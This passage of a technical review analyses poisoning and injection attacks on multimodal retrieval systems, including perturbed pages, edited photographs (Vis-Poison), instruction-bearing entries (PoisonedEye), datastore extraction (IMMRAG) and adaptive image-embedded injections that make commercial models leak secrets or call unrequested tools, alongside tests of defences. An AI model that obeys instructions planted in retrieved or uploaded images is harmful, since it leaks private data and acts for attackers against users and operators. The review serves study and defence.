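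Shereen and colleagues also call an attack black-box when the attacker optimises the page for a set of models that includes the target system's own. This attacker has the weights of every model in the set but does not know which ones the system uses. When the attack targeted a single question, the page ranked first in every run with CLIP, in 40% of runs with ColPali and in none with GME. This setup fairly represents an attacker who suspects that a system runs on one of a few public models, but not an attack on a model that only its owner holds.

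An attacker can generate a poisoned page without gradients by asking a commercial model to draw one that fits the question and supports the false answer. The result usually contains printed text. Gemini's pages ranked high but had little effect on the answer, while GPT-5's had more effect but ranked first less often. The published prompt also named the dataset, retriever and generator that the system used, so the attacker knew more than the term black-box implies, although it is doubtful that an image model can use such details.

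Generated pages did well when one page had to support separate false answers to two questions, ranking first in 48% of cases. Their average similarity to the false answers was 0.71, comparable to the white-box attack on ColPali. They failed almost completely when the desired reply was a refusal, ranking first for 1% of five related questions and for none in the universal attack. One would expect this of printed text, because a sentence that falsely answers a question also resembles it, which helps retrieval, while a refusal resembles no question in particular.

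The paper's results section calls black-box attacks ineffective for targeted questions, but its conclusion calls them successful. The figures fall between these claims, since perturbations did not transfer to unfamiliar models but pages with ordinary visible content sometimes worked. The abstract of the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 says the systems are robust to black-box universal attacks.

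### More pages, new wording and a judge

Shereen and colleagues tested three defences, all against white-box attackers. The simplest is to give the generator five pages instead of one, which stopped attacks optimised for a single page. When the attacker prepared for five pages, the attack partly recovered with CLIP, where the similarity was 0.57 for the targeted goal and 0.54 for the universal goal. With ColPali and GME, the similarity stayed near zero. They conclude that more pages do not guarantee robustness, which is true, but this simple measure defeated even the adapted attack with the two retrievers suited to documents. They ran the test only with SmolVLM as the generator.

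The same test is the only one in the study that measures the answer after an actual search. With one page retrieved, the targeted attack scored 1.00 with CLIP, 0.56 with GME and −0.11 with ColPali, so it did not work end to end against ColPali. The universal attack's reported score of 0.98 with ColPali and one retrieved page is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which ColPali never ranked the poisoned page first.

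Paraphrasing the question before the search did little to keep the poisoned page out, as Ha and colleagues had found for captioned images. Only ColPali's targeted results changed much. In the clearest case, the share ranked first fell from 60% to 20%. Shereen and colleagues say the effect on the generator was also unchanged, but in their detailed results the similarity fell for all nine combinations of models, in one case from 1.00 to 0.59. Some of these scores are far below those of a typical failed targeted attack, so the target answers may have differed between the tests, which makes the size of the drop uncertain.

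The third defence uses a VLM to judge whether the retrieved pages are relevant to the question, and whether the answer is faithful to the pages and relevant to the question. The page relevance check is close to the yes-or-no question used in RagVL's reranker, so it gives some idea of how a reranker might respond. InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL approved at most 3% of the attacked cases on average under any of the three criteria, but SmolVLM judged the poisoned page relevant in 63% of targeted cases.

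When an attacker added a particular judge to the objective, that judge's average approval rates rose to between 79% and 100%, but the same pages did not fool the other judges. Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge does not improve robustness, which seems too pessimistic, because a capable judge whose weights the attacker lacked caught nearly everything in this test. The test leaves out how often the judges would reject legitimate pages and answers, and without that figure an operator can't tell whether the defence is usable.

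The judges' task was also easy in one respect, because the white-box pages started out irrelevant to every question and still looked irrelevant. A page that GPT-5 designs to address the question would probably pass a relevance check, and if the answer repeats what is printed on the page, the answer would pass the faithfulness check too. A text-only experiment in *SilentRetrieval* (2026) suggests that rerankers have a similar weakness. Adding a reranker only reduced the share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%.

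Shereen and colleagues did not test whether the perturbations survive compression, which many systems apply to uploaded files. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) provides some evidence from another task, where perturbed figures in a scientific paper raise the score that a VLM reviewer gives it. Resizing and JPEG compression together reduced the average score increase from 12.2 to 8.9 points for one standard method, and by a similar proportion for two others. Those figures did not have to be retrieved first, so compression might weaken a poisoned page's attack more than this if the page's rank depended on a narrow margin.

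### What private models protect against

The transfer results are encouraging for an operator who keeps both models private. An attacker without access to the weights could not make one page block every question, and invisible changes optimised on other models did not get a page retrieved. This protection depends on the weights being unavailable, but a company that runs ColPali on its own servers is still using a public model. Combining a public retriever with a private generator gives partial protection, since the attacker may displace the right page but can't easily dictate the answer.

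Keeping the models secret protects much less against readable falsehoods. An attacker can print a wrong ferry time on a convincing timetable without knowing anything about the models, and a system that reads pages well will read this one too. Text attacks seem to transfer better in general. In *SilentRetrieval*, poisoned passages optimised on one text retriever reached the top ten of five others for 64.7% of queries on average. The figure was 61.4% for ColBERTv2, the text retriever whose scoring method ColPali inherited, so matching by many vectors gave it only slight protection.

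The study tested only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, so it remains open how well the results hold for larger ones. Shereen and colleagues expect larger models to be just as vulnerable, because models from 256 million to 4 billion parameters gave similar results, but they tested no proprietary retriever or generator. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest thing to a reply is *Vis-Poison*, which attacks with edited photographs. It argues that the gradient-based page attack is limited when it must transfer, and that the generated pages still rely on words, even if these are printed in the image. Both points agree with the original results. The second matters for defence, because an operator can run character recognition on a page and check the printed claims as text, though this would not reveal a perturbation.

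## Vis-Poison: edited photographs as false evidence

In Vis-Poison, an attack published in August 2026, the attacker uses an image editor to change one detail in a genuine photograph so that a false answer looks true, then adds the edited copy to the collection. The edited photograph gives an operator no printed claim to extract and check. The attack uses no false caption, instruction or computed perturbation, and the attacker needs no access to the system's models. In tests with six large VLMs, the system gave the attacker's answer in between 40.16% and 65.40% of attempts.

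The edits are small. One test question is about the colour of the downspouts on the Bull & Stirrup, a pub in Chester. They are red, and the attacker wants the system to answer "black", so the editor only has to recolour them. In another case, the editor replaces the book in a Rembrandt self-portrait with a sword.

### Why the search still finds the picture

Vis-Poison tested two search designs. One searches generated captions and keeps the original image for the generator, and the other searches image vectors. Both describe the image in general terms before anyone asks a question, and a small edit hardly changes that description.

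If an attacker recolours the tourist office's red lighthouse green, a summary such as "a lighthouse on a headland" stays the same, and a more detailed one changes by a single word. The image vector moves a little, from *u* to *u* + *d*. If the vectors have length one, the similarity to a question vector *v* changes by roughly *d* · *v*. This change should be small for the question "What colour is the lighthouse at Port Ellery?", which contains neither "red" nor "green" and so should match both versions about equally well. The same is true of most questions of this kind, because people ask about a detail when they do not know it.

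The generator does receive the question, and the word "colour" directs its attention to the lighthouse's paint, which the attacker changed. The edit therefore has little effect on retrieval but a large effect on the answer.

An edited photograph of the right pub ranks high because it still shows that pub, so the attacker does not need the retriever's weights, which the gradient-based attacks required.

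### Plan, edit, verify

Three models produce the poisoned image. A planner receives the question, the false answer and the genuine photograph, and describes an edit that would make the answer true. An image editor makes the edit. A verifier then checks whether the edited picture clearly supports the false answer. If not, the planner revises the instruction.

Vis-Poison obtained 4,416 approved images from 6,046 attempts (73%) and drew its test cases only from the approved ones. The reported success rates therefore leave out about a quarter of the questions that the attacker tried to corrupt. In a smaller experiment with 180 cases, GPT-5.4 gave the false answer 73.9% of the time with the 134 images that the verifier approved, and 60.0% of the time with all 180. For Qwen3.6-Plus, the figures were 73.1% and 61.1%. If the two sets differ only in the 46 rejected images, those images produced the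 false answer in roughly 20% to 26% of cases.

A real attacker can also discard failed edits, so filtering is fair in itself. But the higher figure estimates only how often an approved image works, while the lower one estimates how often an attacker who picks a question at random gets the desired answer from the generator.

The verifier, Gemma 4-31B, also decides whether a generator's answer matches the attacker's. Using one model for both tasks could inflate the results if its standard for a match differs from a person's. Vis-Poison compares the model's judgements with human ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 or 0.90 for answers and 0.73 for images. The scoring of answers therefore looks sound. The lower figure for images means that some approved pictures did not clearly show the false detail to a human, which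 would, if anything, make the attack less successful. Because a VLM selected the images, the test may also favour edits that VLMs interpret in the same way, including those a person would find unconvincing.

The judge also accepts paraphrases and approximate matches, whereas Ha and colleagues required an exact match on MultimodalQA, so the two success rates do not show which attack is more effective.

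### Two rates multiplied

The main test has 1,260 cases, split evenly across nine kinds of edit and between easy and hard questions. The questions come from WebQA, which RagVL also used. The background collections contain up to 30,000 everyday photographs from COCO or Flickr30k, two public image datasets. The generators are Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-Plus, Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

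The attack succeeds only if the retriever finds the edited photograph and the generator then accepts it. If the two steps are independent,

*P*(success) = *P*(retrieved) × *P*(attacker's answer | edited photograph).

GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer in 70.1% of cases when it received the edited photograph directly. Multiplying this rate by the retrieval rate predicts how often the whole system will give that answer. The table shows these predictions for the lowest and highest retrieval rates in each setting, with 30,000 entries and all figures in percent.

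| Search method and collection | Retrieved | Predicted success | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image vectors, COCO, lowest | 66.75 | 46.8 | 47.2 |
| Image vectors, COCO, highest | 84.05 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Image vectors, Flickr30k, lowest | 70.87 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
| Image vectors, Flickr30k, highest | 87.70 | 61.5 | 60.7 |
| Captions, COCO, lowest | 57.2 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Captions, COCO, highest | 79.8 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
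| Captions, Flickr30k, lowest | 67.0 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| Captions, Flickr30k, highest | 88.0 | 61.7 | 62.6 |

All eight predictions are within one percentage point of the reported result, so edits that are easy to retrieve appear to be about as convincing as the others. An operator can therefore estimate the effect of changing one stage without rerunning the whole experiment. For example, substituting GPT-5.4's 60.0% score on unfiltered edits into the second row would give about 50% instead of 59%.

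Most of the variation comes from retrieval. The six generators gave the attacker's answer for 68.1% to 73.1% of the edited photographs, while the retrieval rate on COCO ranged from 57.2% to 79.8% depending on the captioning model alone. Among the image retrievers, CLIP found the fewest edited photographs and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B found the most. A better retriever thus helps this attacker, because it is more likely to find the photograph the question is about.

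As the COCO collection grew from 1,000 to 30,000 entries, the retrieval rate fell from 88.65% to 66.75% with CLIP and from 94.60% to 84.05% with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. The tests stop at 30,000 entries, but many real collections hold millions of images. The rate would probably fall further in those, though how far depends on what the other images show.

The edited images had little competition in these tests. COCO and Flickr30k consist of ordinary photographs of streets, meals, pets and the like, and few of them could pass for a named pub in Chester. The genuine photograph was probably not in the collection either. Its vector would be almost the same as the edited copy's, so each would probably come first about half the time, and the edited copy would find a first-place rate of 94.60% very hard to reach. (The close fit of the predictions suggests that the retrieval rate does count first places.)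 A picture archive or a shop may well have the original and several other views of the same object in its collection, and these would take some first places from the edited copy.

Neither design includes a reranker. Adding one might raise the attack's success, as in MM-PoisonRAG, by promoting edited photographs that the retriever ranked second or third. However, the effect needs testing and could be smaller than in MM-PoisonRAG, because only MM-PoisonRAG's false entries had captions written to fit the question.

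Llama 4 Maverick dates from 2025 and the other generators from 2026. Several of the same companies have since released newer models, but there seem to be no published tests of Vis-Poison on them. The results show no sign that general ability protects a model. Llama 4 Maverick was the weakest of the six at answering from genuine photographs, but it accepted false ones at about the average rate.

### When the model already knows the answer

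Vis-Poison kept the questions that a model can answer without retrieval, which Ha and colleagues had left out, and used three measures to test whether a model's own knowledge protects it. The override rate (POR) is the share of questions answered correctly closed-book for which the edited photograph makes the generator give the attacker's answer. For questions the generator gets wrong closed-book, CHR is the share that the genuine photograph corrects, and PIR is the share for which the edited photograph produces the attacker's answer.

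| Generator | Correct closed-book | Correct with genuine photograph | Attacker's answer with edited photograph | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.1 | 86.0 | 69.5 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 70.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 50.9 | 87.1 | 69.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.3 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 59.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0 | 86.1 | 73.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 54.0 | 82.9 | 68.1 | 62.4 |
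| Average | 49.3 | 83.6 | 69.8 | 62.4 |

On average, the edited photograph overrode a correct closed-book answer in 62.4% of cases. The table also allows an estimate for the questions that the generators could not answer. If *a* is closed-book accuracy, then

attack success = *a* × POR + (1 − *a*) × PIR.

Substituting the averages gives 69.8 = 0.493 × 62.4 + 0.507 × PIR, so PIR is about 77%. The attack's success rate therefore fell from about 77% to 62%, or by roughly a fifth, when the model knew the answer. If knowledge had a similar effect in MM-PoisonRAG, that attack's success rate over all questions would be nearer the top of the range that remains possible given its filtering. This is only a rough indication because the attacks and models differ.

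The generators answered correctly 83.6% of the time when given the genuine photographs, so they could have given the attacker's answer at most 16.4% of the time without an attack. The edit therefore accounts for at least 53 of the 69.8 points.

The override rate probably counts some lucky guesses as knowledge. One test question, for example, asks whether an 1849 coin has an odd or even number of stars, and a model that guesses will be right half the time. The override rate was 69.1% on hard questions, where the generators were right only 20.6% of the time closed-book, and 60.6% on easy ones, where they were right 78.1% of the time. The 60.6% figure is probably the better estimate of how often a picture overrides knowledge rather than a lucky guess.

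The generator's instructions also favoured the attacker, because they told it to base its answer on the retrieved image. A model that reports black downspouts is therefore following those instructions, and it might still correctly answer "red" if asked without the picture.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested whether a picture can change a VLM's answer even when the question asks for general knowledge. They used 469 pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. With normally coloured pictures, five VLMs answered correctly at least 91.7% of the time. With the recoloured ones, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models tended to report the colour in the picture. The override in Vis-Poison is therefore unlikely to result only from following instructions.

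The same experiments suggest a mechanism. These models divide attention among many parallel units called heads. Lietzow and colleagues found that answers from stored knowledge depended on 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network. Disabling these heads switched 68% to 96% of the knowledge-based answers to the colour in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers that already followed the picture. The models seem to answer from the picture by default and to need an extra step to answer from stored knowledge. They had only 3 to 10 billion parameters, and within two families the larger version was less influenced by the picture, so the large generators in Vis-Poison may behave differently in detail.

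It is debatable whether an override is a fault. Operators add retrieval so that new evidence can replace outdated knowledge, and the genuine photographs raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%. A generator that always answered from memory would resist Vis-Poison but lose this gain. Operators need a way to tell good evidence from bad, and a single convincing photograph provides little basis for doing so.

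Models may also be somewhat more likely to follow images than text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a passage that contradicted their closed-book answer, once as text and once as a picture of the same text. They kept only questions to which a model had given the same closed-book answer five times, a stricter test of knowledge than Vis-Poison's. On the ConflictQA dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture 2.5 times as often as the text, and GPT-5.4 followed it about 1.4 times as often. For most of the open models the difference was small, and two LLaVA models followed the text more often. These pictures contained only words, so the result may not extend to photographs.

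### Colour is easier to falsify than position

Overall, the generators gave the attacker's answer to 76.4% of hard questions and 63.3% of easy ones. On hard questions that a generator could not answer closed-book, the false photograph produced the attacker's answer more often than the genuine photograph produced the right one, whereas on easy questions the genuine photograph did better. The false photographs may have been more effective on those hard questions because the planner designs the false detail to answer the question, while the original photographer had no reason to make the true detail easy to see.

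The kind of edit made a larger difference. These are the average success rates over the six generators when they received the edited photograph:

| What the edit changes | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| Object replaced by another | 83.0% |
| Sign, label or number in the scene | 78.6% |
| Surface, such as texture or pattern | 76.3% |
| Person | 74.0% |
| Shape | 59.2% |
| Scene, such as lighting or background | 58.7% |
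| Number of objects | 58.0% |
| Layout | 53.9% |

The team suggests that the least successful edits require more precise spatial or numerical reasoning from the generator. A model that cannot count the stars on a coin will also miscount an altered set. If this is right, the lower success rates do not mean that the models noticed anything suspicious, and the rates may rise as models improve at counting and locating things. Alternatively, the image editor may make such changes less well, leaving the false detail less clear. Accuracy on genuine photographs, broken down by the same nine types, would help to separate the two explanations.

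The main test weights every edit type equally, although colour edits make up 23.5% of the approved images and layout edits only 4.0%. Weighting the types by their share of approved images raises the average from 69.8% to about 73%, so equal weighting slightly understates the attack's effectiveness.

The attack uses no text, except that the editor may alter words already in the scene, such as the name on a shopfront. It may not add a caption or banner. Excluding edits to signs lowers the average only to 68.8%, so the result does not depend on them.

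### Forgery detection

The team tested its filters on 180 cases. The image check was TruFor, a 2023 forgery detector that looks for inconsistencies within a picture, such as differences in noise. It blocked 7 of the edited photographs (3.89%). TruFor's average score was 0.11, far below the threshold of 0.5, so lowering the threshold slightly would not have helped much.

*TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) explains why TruFor was a poor choice for this kind of edit. Some editing tools paste a generated patch into the original photograph, which leaves a boundary between two sets of traces. Others regenerate the whole picture, which removes the boundary even though only one object looks different. The paper uses the F1 score to measure how well detectors mark the edited area, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. TruFor scored 0.75 on pasted edits and 0.14 on regenerated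 ones. CAT-Net, another detector, fell from 0.89 to 0.02.

Edits are even harder to detect when they look plausible. *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares believable and absurd edits to the same object in the same photograph; one absurd edit gives a cat an extra head. Detectors located the believable edits less accurately in 26 of 27 comparisons. On believable edits made with FLUX.2, a recent editor, the area that the detector TruFor marked had an average overlap of only 0.04 to 0.05 with the area that had changed, where 1 would be perfect. Vis-Poison's edits are also designed to be believable. However, the paper's benchmark measures whether a detector finds the right area, and an operator may only need to know that a picture is suspect.

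Detectors trained on modern edits do better. Mareen and colleagues retrained the MMFusion detector on regenerated pictures and raised its average F1 score from 0.13 to 0.74, but detectors trained on one editor's output did badly on another's. *PromptForge-350k* (2026) provides about 354,000 edited pictures from four newer editors for such training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, argue that image generators leave too little fine variation between neighbouring pixels, and report that a detector based on this also works on pictures from editors it was not trained on. The 3.89% result comes from one older tool, so it is weak evidence of what the best current detector would catch.

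Mareen and colleagues note that detectors of generated images can also flag honest photographs that ordinary software has sharpened or enlarged with a generative model. They found that generative enlargement also weakens the traces of a real edit. An operator who rejected every picture with generative traces would therefore lose legitimate entries and could still miss an edited picture that someone had enlarged afterwards.

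### Checking the caption

For the text check, GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each edited photograph. One tool then searched the caption for hidden instructions, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked the caption's claims on the web. Together, the two checks blocked 41 of 180 cases (22.78%).

The check fails, and retrieval works, because the caption is a general summary written without the user's question and often leaves out the false detail. The fact-checker was also instructed to accept any claim it could not clearly refute, and few websites discuss details such as a pub's downspouts. The paper does not report how many genuine photographs the same check would block, so it is unclear whether even the 22.78% is worth having.

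The team compared Vis-Poison with three earlier attacks on the same 180 cases. The text check blocked PoisonedEye, which relies on an injected instruction, every time. It often blocked MM-PoisonRAG and PoisonedRAG, an attack on text-only systems, because both state the false claim in words. The result for MM-PoisonRAG is encouraging because web search provides the independent source that the defences in the original tests lacked.

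The comparison is less informative about Vis-Poison because the checker received a caption that might omit the false claim, whereas for the other attacks it received the attacker's own text. A fairer check would ask the VLM the user's question first and then fact-check its answer, such as "the downspouts are black". This would take more computation because it has to run for every question instead of once for every image, and the team did not test it. The filters the team did test are general-purpose tools rather than defences built for image retrieval systems such as IRAG.

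### Three photographs instead of one

In the last check, the generators received the top three images instead of one in 180 cases where the edited photograph ranked first. Average success fell from 70.6% to 63.1%, or by about 13 cases. The decline was largest for Llama 4 Maverick (11.1 points) and GPT-5.4 (10.6), and smallest for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (3.3). With only 180 cases, differences of this size between models may be due to chance.

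Extra pages helped much more against Shereen and colleagues' poisoned page, which depended on a computed perturbation that other images in the prompt can disrupt. An edited photograph misleads the model through its visible content, which two extra pictures can't contradict unless they show the same detail.

The extra images in this test can seldom have contradicted the edited photograph, because they came mostly from an everyday photo collection. The generator typically received one apparently relevant picture and two irrelevant ones, so the result measures how far irrelevant pictures distract from a false one. It does not show what happens when a genuine photograph of the same pub contradicts the edited one, which is the case that extra evidence is supposed to help with. If the original is in the collection, the system could also compare near-identical pictures before answering and flag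 where they differ. This would not reveal which version is true, but the system could then withhold the answer or ask a person to look.

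## PoisonedEye and datastore extraction: instructions that arrive as data

A generator that reports what an edited photograph shows performs the user's task correctly, but from false evidence. An attacker can also put an instruction into a knowledge-base entry, and a generator that follows it performs the attacker's task instead. *PoisonedEye* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the instruction in the text of a retrieved entry. Two studies from September and October 2026 put it in the pixels of an image that came with the user's question, not from the knowledge base. They measure in detail how VLMs respond to such instructions, but they are only indirect evidence about poisoned entries.

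### Why a generator may obey its evidence

Markers in a chat model's prompt separate the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the output of tools. Developers train the model to give the operator priority over the user, and the user priority over tool output. Because the model learns this order from examples, with no software enforcing it, and has to apply it to tokens that all pass through the same attention layers, an unusual prompt can make it get the order wrong.

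Some retrieval systems paste the retrieved entries into the user's part of the prompt, much as Qwen3-VL-Reranker's template puts the candidate beside the query. The markers then don't separate the user's words from the retrieved text, so the model has to tell them apart by wording and layout, which an attacker can imitate.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in its evidence would make it less useful. Someone who photographs a form and asks for help with it wants the model to follow the printed directions. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on the user's goal, which the model can only infer.

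In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (September 2026) suggest that VLMs may treat words in a picture as part of a document rather than as instructions, because they get less training in following instructions from images than from text. They offer this as a possible explanation for why many earlier attacks failed, but do not test it directly.

### Believing, obeying and being steered

An attack success rate can combine three effects that have different causes.

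| Effect | What the attacker supplies | What the generator does | Model weights needed? | Tested with retrieved entries by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believing a false fact | A false claim or an edited photograph | Answers the user's question from it | No | Ha and colleagues (local attacks), *Vis-Poison* |
| Obeying an instruction | A readable order | Carries out a different task | No | Zhang and colleagues |
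| Being steered by a perturbation | Pixel changes with no readable meaning | Writes the words that the optimisation made likely | Usually | Ha and colleagues (full-access attack), Shereen and colleagues |

Changing the question helps to tell a false fact from an instruction. If the tourist office's collection contains a picture that wrongly shows the lighthouse as green, a visitor who asks about its colour may get a wrong answer, but one who asks about opening hours will get the right one. A caption that instructs the model to recommend a particular hotel could affect both answers. A perturbation can also affect many questions, but it usually stops working when the operator changes the model. A false caption or an instruction can still work after the change, because any model that reads well can read it.

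The effects can also occur together. If an attacker writes a caption telling a reranker that the caption is relevant, the text is partly a false claim and partly an instruction. An attacker might also use a perturbation to get an entry retrieved and ordinary text to control the answer.

The distinction matters most for defence. Searching captions for instructions would miss a plausible falsehood, which contains none. Checking claims against an independent source would catch the falsehood but may miss an instruction that makes no claim, and neither check detects a perturbation.

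### One entry with a picture and an order

PoisonedEye attacks systems in which the user submits a picture and a question. For example, a visitor might photograph the lighthouse at Port Ellery and ask when it opens. The system retrieves similar pictures with their texts, and the generator answers from these and the user's picture and question. The attacker adds a single image-text pair to the knowledge base whose text directs the answer.

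The pair has to meet one condition for retrieval and one for generation. PoisonedRAG, the attack on text-only systems, has the same structure. As *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) explains, its passages must rank among the top results for the question and must lead the model to the attacker's answer. For a user's picture *x*, a question *q*, a knowledge base *D* and a poisoned entry *e*, the two conditions are

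*e* ∈ *R*(*x*, *q*; *D* ∪ {*e*}) and *G*(*x*, *q*, *R*(*x*, *q*; *D* ∪ {*e*})) = *y*\*,

where *R* gives the retrieved entries, *G* is the generator and *y*\* is the answer that the attacker wants.

In PoisonedRAG, the same passage must both be retrieved and lead the model to the attacker's answer. In an image-text pair, the picture can be mainly responsible for retrieval and the text for the answer. The user's picture probably makes retrieval easier too. When a retriever compares one photograph with another, the gap between CLIP's question and image clusters doesn't matter, so an ordinary picture of the same lighthouse is already a close match. PoisonedRAG typically adds five passages per question, whereas Zhang and colleagues add one entry. These numbers alone do not show which attack is stronger, because success also depends on how many entries the system retrieves and how many genuine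 ones compete.

Zhang and colleagues also extended the attack from one query to a class of queries. An instruction suits this better than a false fact, because the same instruction can apply whatever the visitor asks, while a false opening time affects only questions about opening times. Retrieval is the harder part, since one picture has to be similar to many pictures the attacker has not seen.

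The argument about the mean direction *m* from the global attacks on captioned images shows why this is possible in principle. Suppose photographs of lighthouses have an average similarity of 0.64 with one another (an invented figure). An image vector that points in their average direction then has a mean similarity of √0.64 = 0.8 to them, so it would typically be closer to a user's lighthouse picture than most pictures of other lighthouses are. A photograph of the same lighthouse with a similarity of 0.9 would still rank above it, so a class-wide attack should work best where the collection has no close match for the user's picture.

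Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as highly effective across several sets of queries, retrievers and VLMs. The models they tested date from mid-2025 at the latest, and developers have since worked on resistance to prompt injection, so the result may not hold for current generators. The attack also requires the system to pass an entry's text to the generator, and *Vis-Poison* notes that some systems use captions only for retrieval. The text check used in *Vis-Poison* blocked PoisonedEye every time, though nobody had adapted the entries to evade it.

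### Extracting a private collection

In PoisonedEye, the attacker controls an entry in the knowledge base and the user is the victim. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user is the attacker, who cannot change the knowledge base and wants to copy as much of it as possible. The attack, IMMRAG, targets systems that reply with an image, such as an assistant that shows a radiologist a comparable scan.

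The attacker has black-box access and knows only what the service is for. Each query pairs a harmless typed request with an image containing a faint written instruction for the generator to reproduce the retrieved image. To reach new parts of the collection, the attacker makes each query image by combining a picture they already had with one recovered earlier. The retriever then tends to find entries whose vectors lie between those of the two pictures.

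Jica and colleagues built their own test systems from three public datasets, which stand in for private collections. The retriever passes one image to the generator, which is either Lumina-MultiImage, an open model, or a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The table shows the results after 2,500 queries. An entry counts as reached if the retriever returned it at least once. An output is a feature match if enough local details, such as corners and edges, agree with the original, and a pixel match if more than 80% of the pixels agree within a set tolerance.

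| Collection (entries) | Generator | Reached | Share reached | Feature matches | Pixel matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology (79,793) | Lumina | 999 | 1.25% | 611 | 103 |
| Radiology (79,793) | Gemini | 909 | 1.14% | 593 | 264 |
| Document scans (10,537) | Lumina | 923 | 8.76% | 208 | 141 |
| Document scans (10,537) | Gemini | 1,043 | 9.90% | 566 | 318 |
| Web photographs (14,154) | Lumina | 748 | 5.28% | 257 | 23 |
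| Web photographs (14,154) | Gemini | 631 | 4.46% | 416 | 98 |

By feature matches, the attacker recovered less than 1% of the radiology collection, 2.0% to 5.4% of the documents and 1.8% to 2.9% of the photographs. Jica and colleagues consider the share of reached images that the generator reproduced, 22.5% to 65.9% by feature matches, more informative because the number reached depends on how long the attack runs. They also warn operators not to be reassured by the low coverage, though coverage does not rise in proportion to the number of queries. The last 500 queries reached only a fifth to a third as many new entries as the first 500, and in a separate test with up to 5,000 queries the attack reached at most 15.5% of the documents. Even so, a leak of a few hundred scans would be serious for a hospital.

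Some of the feature matches are probably false. Jica and colleagues found that the measure also matches unrelated pictures, in 5.2% to 12.7% of cases according to one passage and one to two in ten according to another. For Lumina on documents, 2,500 queries produced 299 matches, counting repeats. That rate, about 12%, is within both ranges, so many of the 208 supposed copies could be chance matches. Lumina also turned the documents' text into illegible noise. The other five results are well above the chance rate, and pixel matches, which almost never occur between unrelated pictures, confirm that copying took place.

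It is less clear how much of the copying results from obeying the instruction. In a comparison with 500 queries per collection, the attack recovered 585 images with the instruction inside the picture and 607 with it in the typed request. This suggests that moving the instruction into the picture makes the attack only slightly less effective. But both versions included the instruction, and a system built to return a relevant image might often return a near-copy of what it retrieved without being told to.

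The generators also often copied the attacker's query image instead of the retrieved one. By feature matches on radiology, Gemini reproduced 593 retrieved images and 546 query images. On documents, it reproduced 566 retrieved images and 613 query images. These counts overlap because the query image may itself contain an earlier copy of an entry. Lumina's gap on radiology was much wider, with 611 retrieved images to 201 query images, which Jica and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction has an effect.

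All these rates are for undefended systems, with one run per configuration. Jica and colleagues assume that operators inspect typed text but not images, and they did not run a detector on either. They expect that extracting text from incoming images and searching it for instructions would stop the current version of the attack, although nearly every legitimate image in a document service is full of text. Limiting queries should also help, as should comparing each output with the retrieved image and withholding near-copies. However, withholding near-copies conflicts with the purpose of a service meant to show users similar scans.

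### Current commercial models

The attack in the extraction study only needed the system to copy one picture. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested a harder attack, in which a VLM had to produce an exact, harmful output while the user asked for something else. Each of the 100 test cases paired a scanned document with an ordinary question about it, and the attacker controlled only the image. One goal was to make the model reveal a specific private detail about a fictional person that the operator had told it to keep secret. The other was to make it call a specified software tool with the correct arguments, although the user's question did not require it.

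The attack uses readable text in the image and needs no access to the target model's weights. A second language model repeatedly rewrites the text based on the target's replies, with up to 1,600 queries per image. The attack success rate is the percentage of test cases in which the target produces the required detail or tool call. The last column gives the rate for an earlier method that describes the attacker's goal in plain language and does not adapt to the replies.

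| Model | Private detail | Tool call | Tool call, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 47 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 85 | 18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 100 | 96 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B-Instruct | 82 | 85 | 1 |

The same models can therefore look safe or vulnerable depending on how hard the attacker tries. Rephrasing the goal in the text raised the average success rate for tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7% without any search. The rate was still only 4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% for GPT-5.5, but the repeated attempts raised both to 47%. A test with a fixed list of injected instructions would have missed most of this risk.

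Perturbations computed on other models nearly always failed. Two of the methods that Chen, Tsai and colleagues tested never succeeded, even though one optimised the image on three open VLMs at once, with no limit on how much the pixels could change. A third method succeeded in at most 1% of cases for private details and 10% for tool calls. The perturbed pages that Shereen and colleagues tested had also failed to transfer to other models.

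The perturbations may have failed to transfer in these tests because a generator can give so many different replies. With a vocabulary of *N* tokens, there are *N*ᴸ possible replies of length *L*, and a tool call fails if a single argument is wrong. A reranker that compares "yes" with "no" has a much simpler output, so these failures do not establish that a perturbation would also fail to change an unfamiliar reranker's score.

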